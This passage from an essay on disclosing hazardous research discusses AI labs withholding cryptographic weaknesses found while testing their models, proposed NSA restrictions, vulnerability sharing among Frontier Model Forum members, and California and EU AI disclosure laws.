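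Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

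None of these official statements names an algorithm. Neither the companies nor the government has said who would make the final decision if they disagreed, or when the details might become public.

Withholding the details is easier to justify here than it was for the lattice papers, because these weaknesses affect systems that people use now. Defenders also don't need to know the flaw to protect themselves, since they can switch to the new standards. Few hazardous findings affect systems that already have a replacement available. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned, and most other organisations will probably take longer. Even a complete switch won't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

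Secrecy may not last that long. If two companies separately found weaknesses, a third may do so too, and the companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement also revealed that there was something to find, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described. Specialists immediately began to guess what it was. One, Filippo Valsorda, worked backwards from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. The government had to say something to make organisations hurry, and it is hard to give useful instructions without such clues.

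Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, criticises the choice of spokesman in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He observes that NIST is responsible for civilian standards but said very little, so the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. The NSA protects American secrets and breaks other people's codes. If it already knew about a weakness and was using it, it would have its own reason to keep the details quiet. Soghoian asks whether it knew, which nobody can answer without access to classified information.

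As Soghoian understands it, the outside cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and could lose access to the most important event of their careers if they talked. He wants experts to be briefed and free to talk, with NIST speaking for the government. He also fears that organisations with so little information will rush the change and break important systems. One compromise would be to let a few independent cryptographers see the findings and publish only their judgement of how serious the findings are. The review group did almost the same for the lattice papers, although in that case readers could check its work.

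The government's role may grow. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. The proposals could require researchers to have security clearances and give the government a first look at findings, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), which also relays Reuters' report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. Soghoian describes the same report as saying that the NSA had already shut the research down. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

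A first look would give officials time to protect critical systems, and it resembles what the companies did voluntarily. Requiring security clearances would be a much bigger change. The United States generally grants them only to its own citizens, so the requirement could exclude some of the people best able to check a result, including members of the review group. Miller and Selgelid had warned that governments tend to overvalue security.

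Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good argument for continuing to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't settle whether to publish them. The two companies have kept theirs private.

### Telling competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI were able to issue a joint statement partly because each knew the other had found something. In 2019 OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact about copies of GPT-2. The large companies now have a regular channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

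Such an agreement is most useful for a flaw that several companies' models share. If one company discovers a phrase that defeats its model's safeguards, it can warn the others, who can then test and repair their own models before anyone publishes the phrase. Each company gains from the others' warnings, so taking part serves its own interests as well as safety.

Describing the student's shortcut to five competitors would be a poor way to handle it, because that would spread the cheaper training method she was worried about, and her employer would lose its advantage. The companies might instead agree in general terms not to use certain methods, but they would have trouble checking one another, and competitors who agree to hold back a product improvement can get into trouble under competition law.

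Sharing also makes leaks more likely. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders can't tell how often members use it or whether they hold back their most embarrassing problems. The Forum's members don't include the Chinese companies that build some of the strongest openly available models.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a company can tell officials about a hazard without making it public.

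The law lets a company remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could still call a commercial secret a safety matter, but someone may later be able to compare its written reason with the removed passage.

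The act also protects certain employees who work on these risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. Workshop participants had feared that organisations without legal protection would suppress worrying findings. The act provides only part of what the participants wanted, since a company that admits to a problem may still face lawsuits and bad publicity.

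The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. As in California, these duties mostly concern a company's own models and the harm they might do.

The student's shortcut would probably fall outside these rules, because it is neither an incident nor an assessment of a particular model. Her employer could keep it secret indefinitely while using it to train every new model, and would not have to tell anyone whether the secrecy was meant to protect the public or the company's profits.
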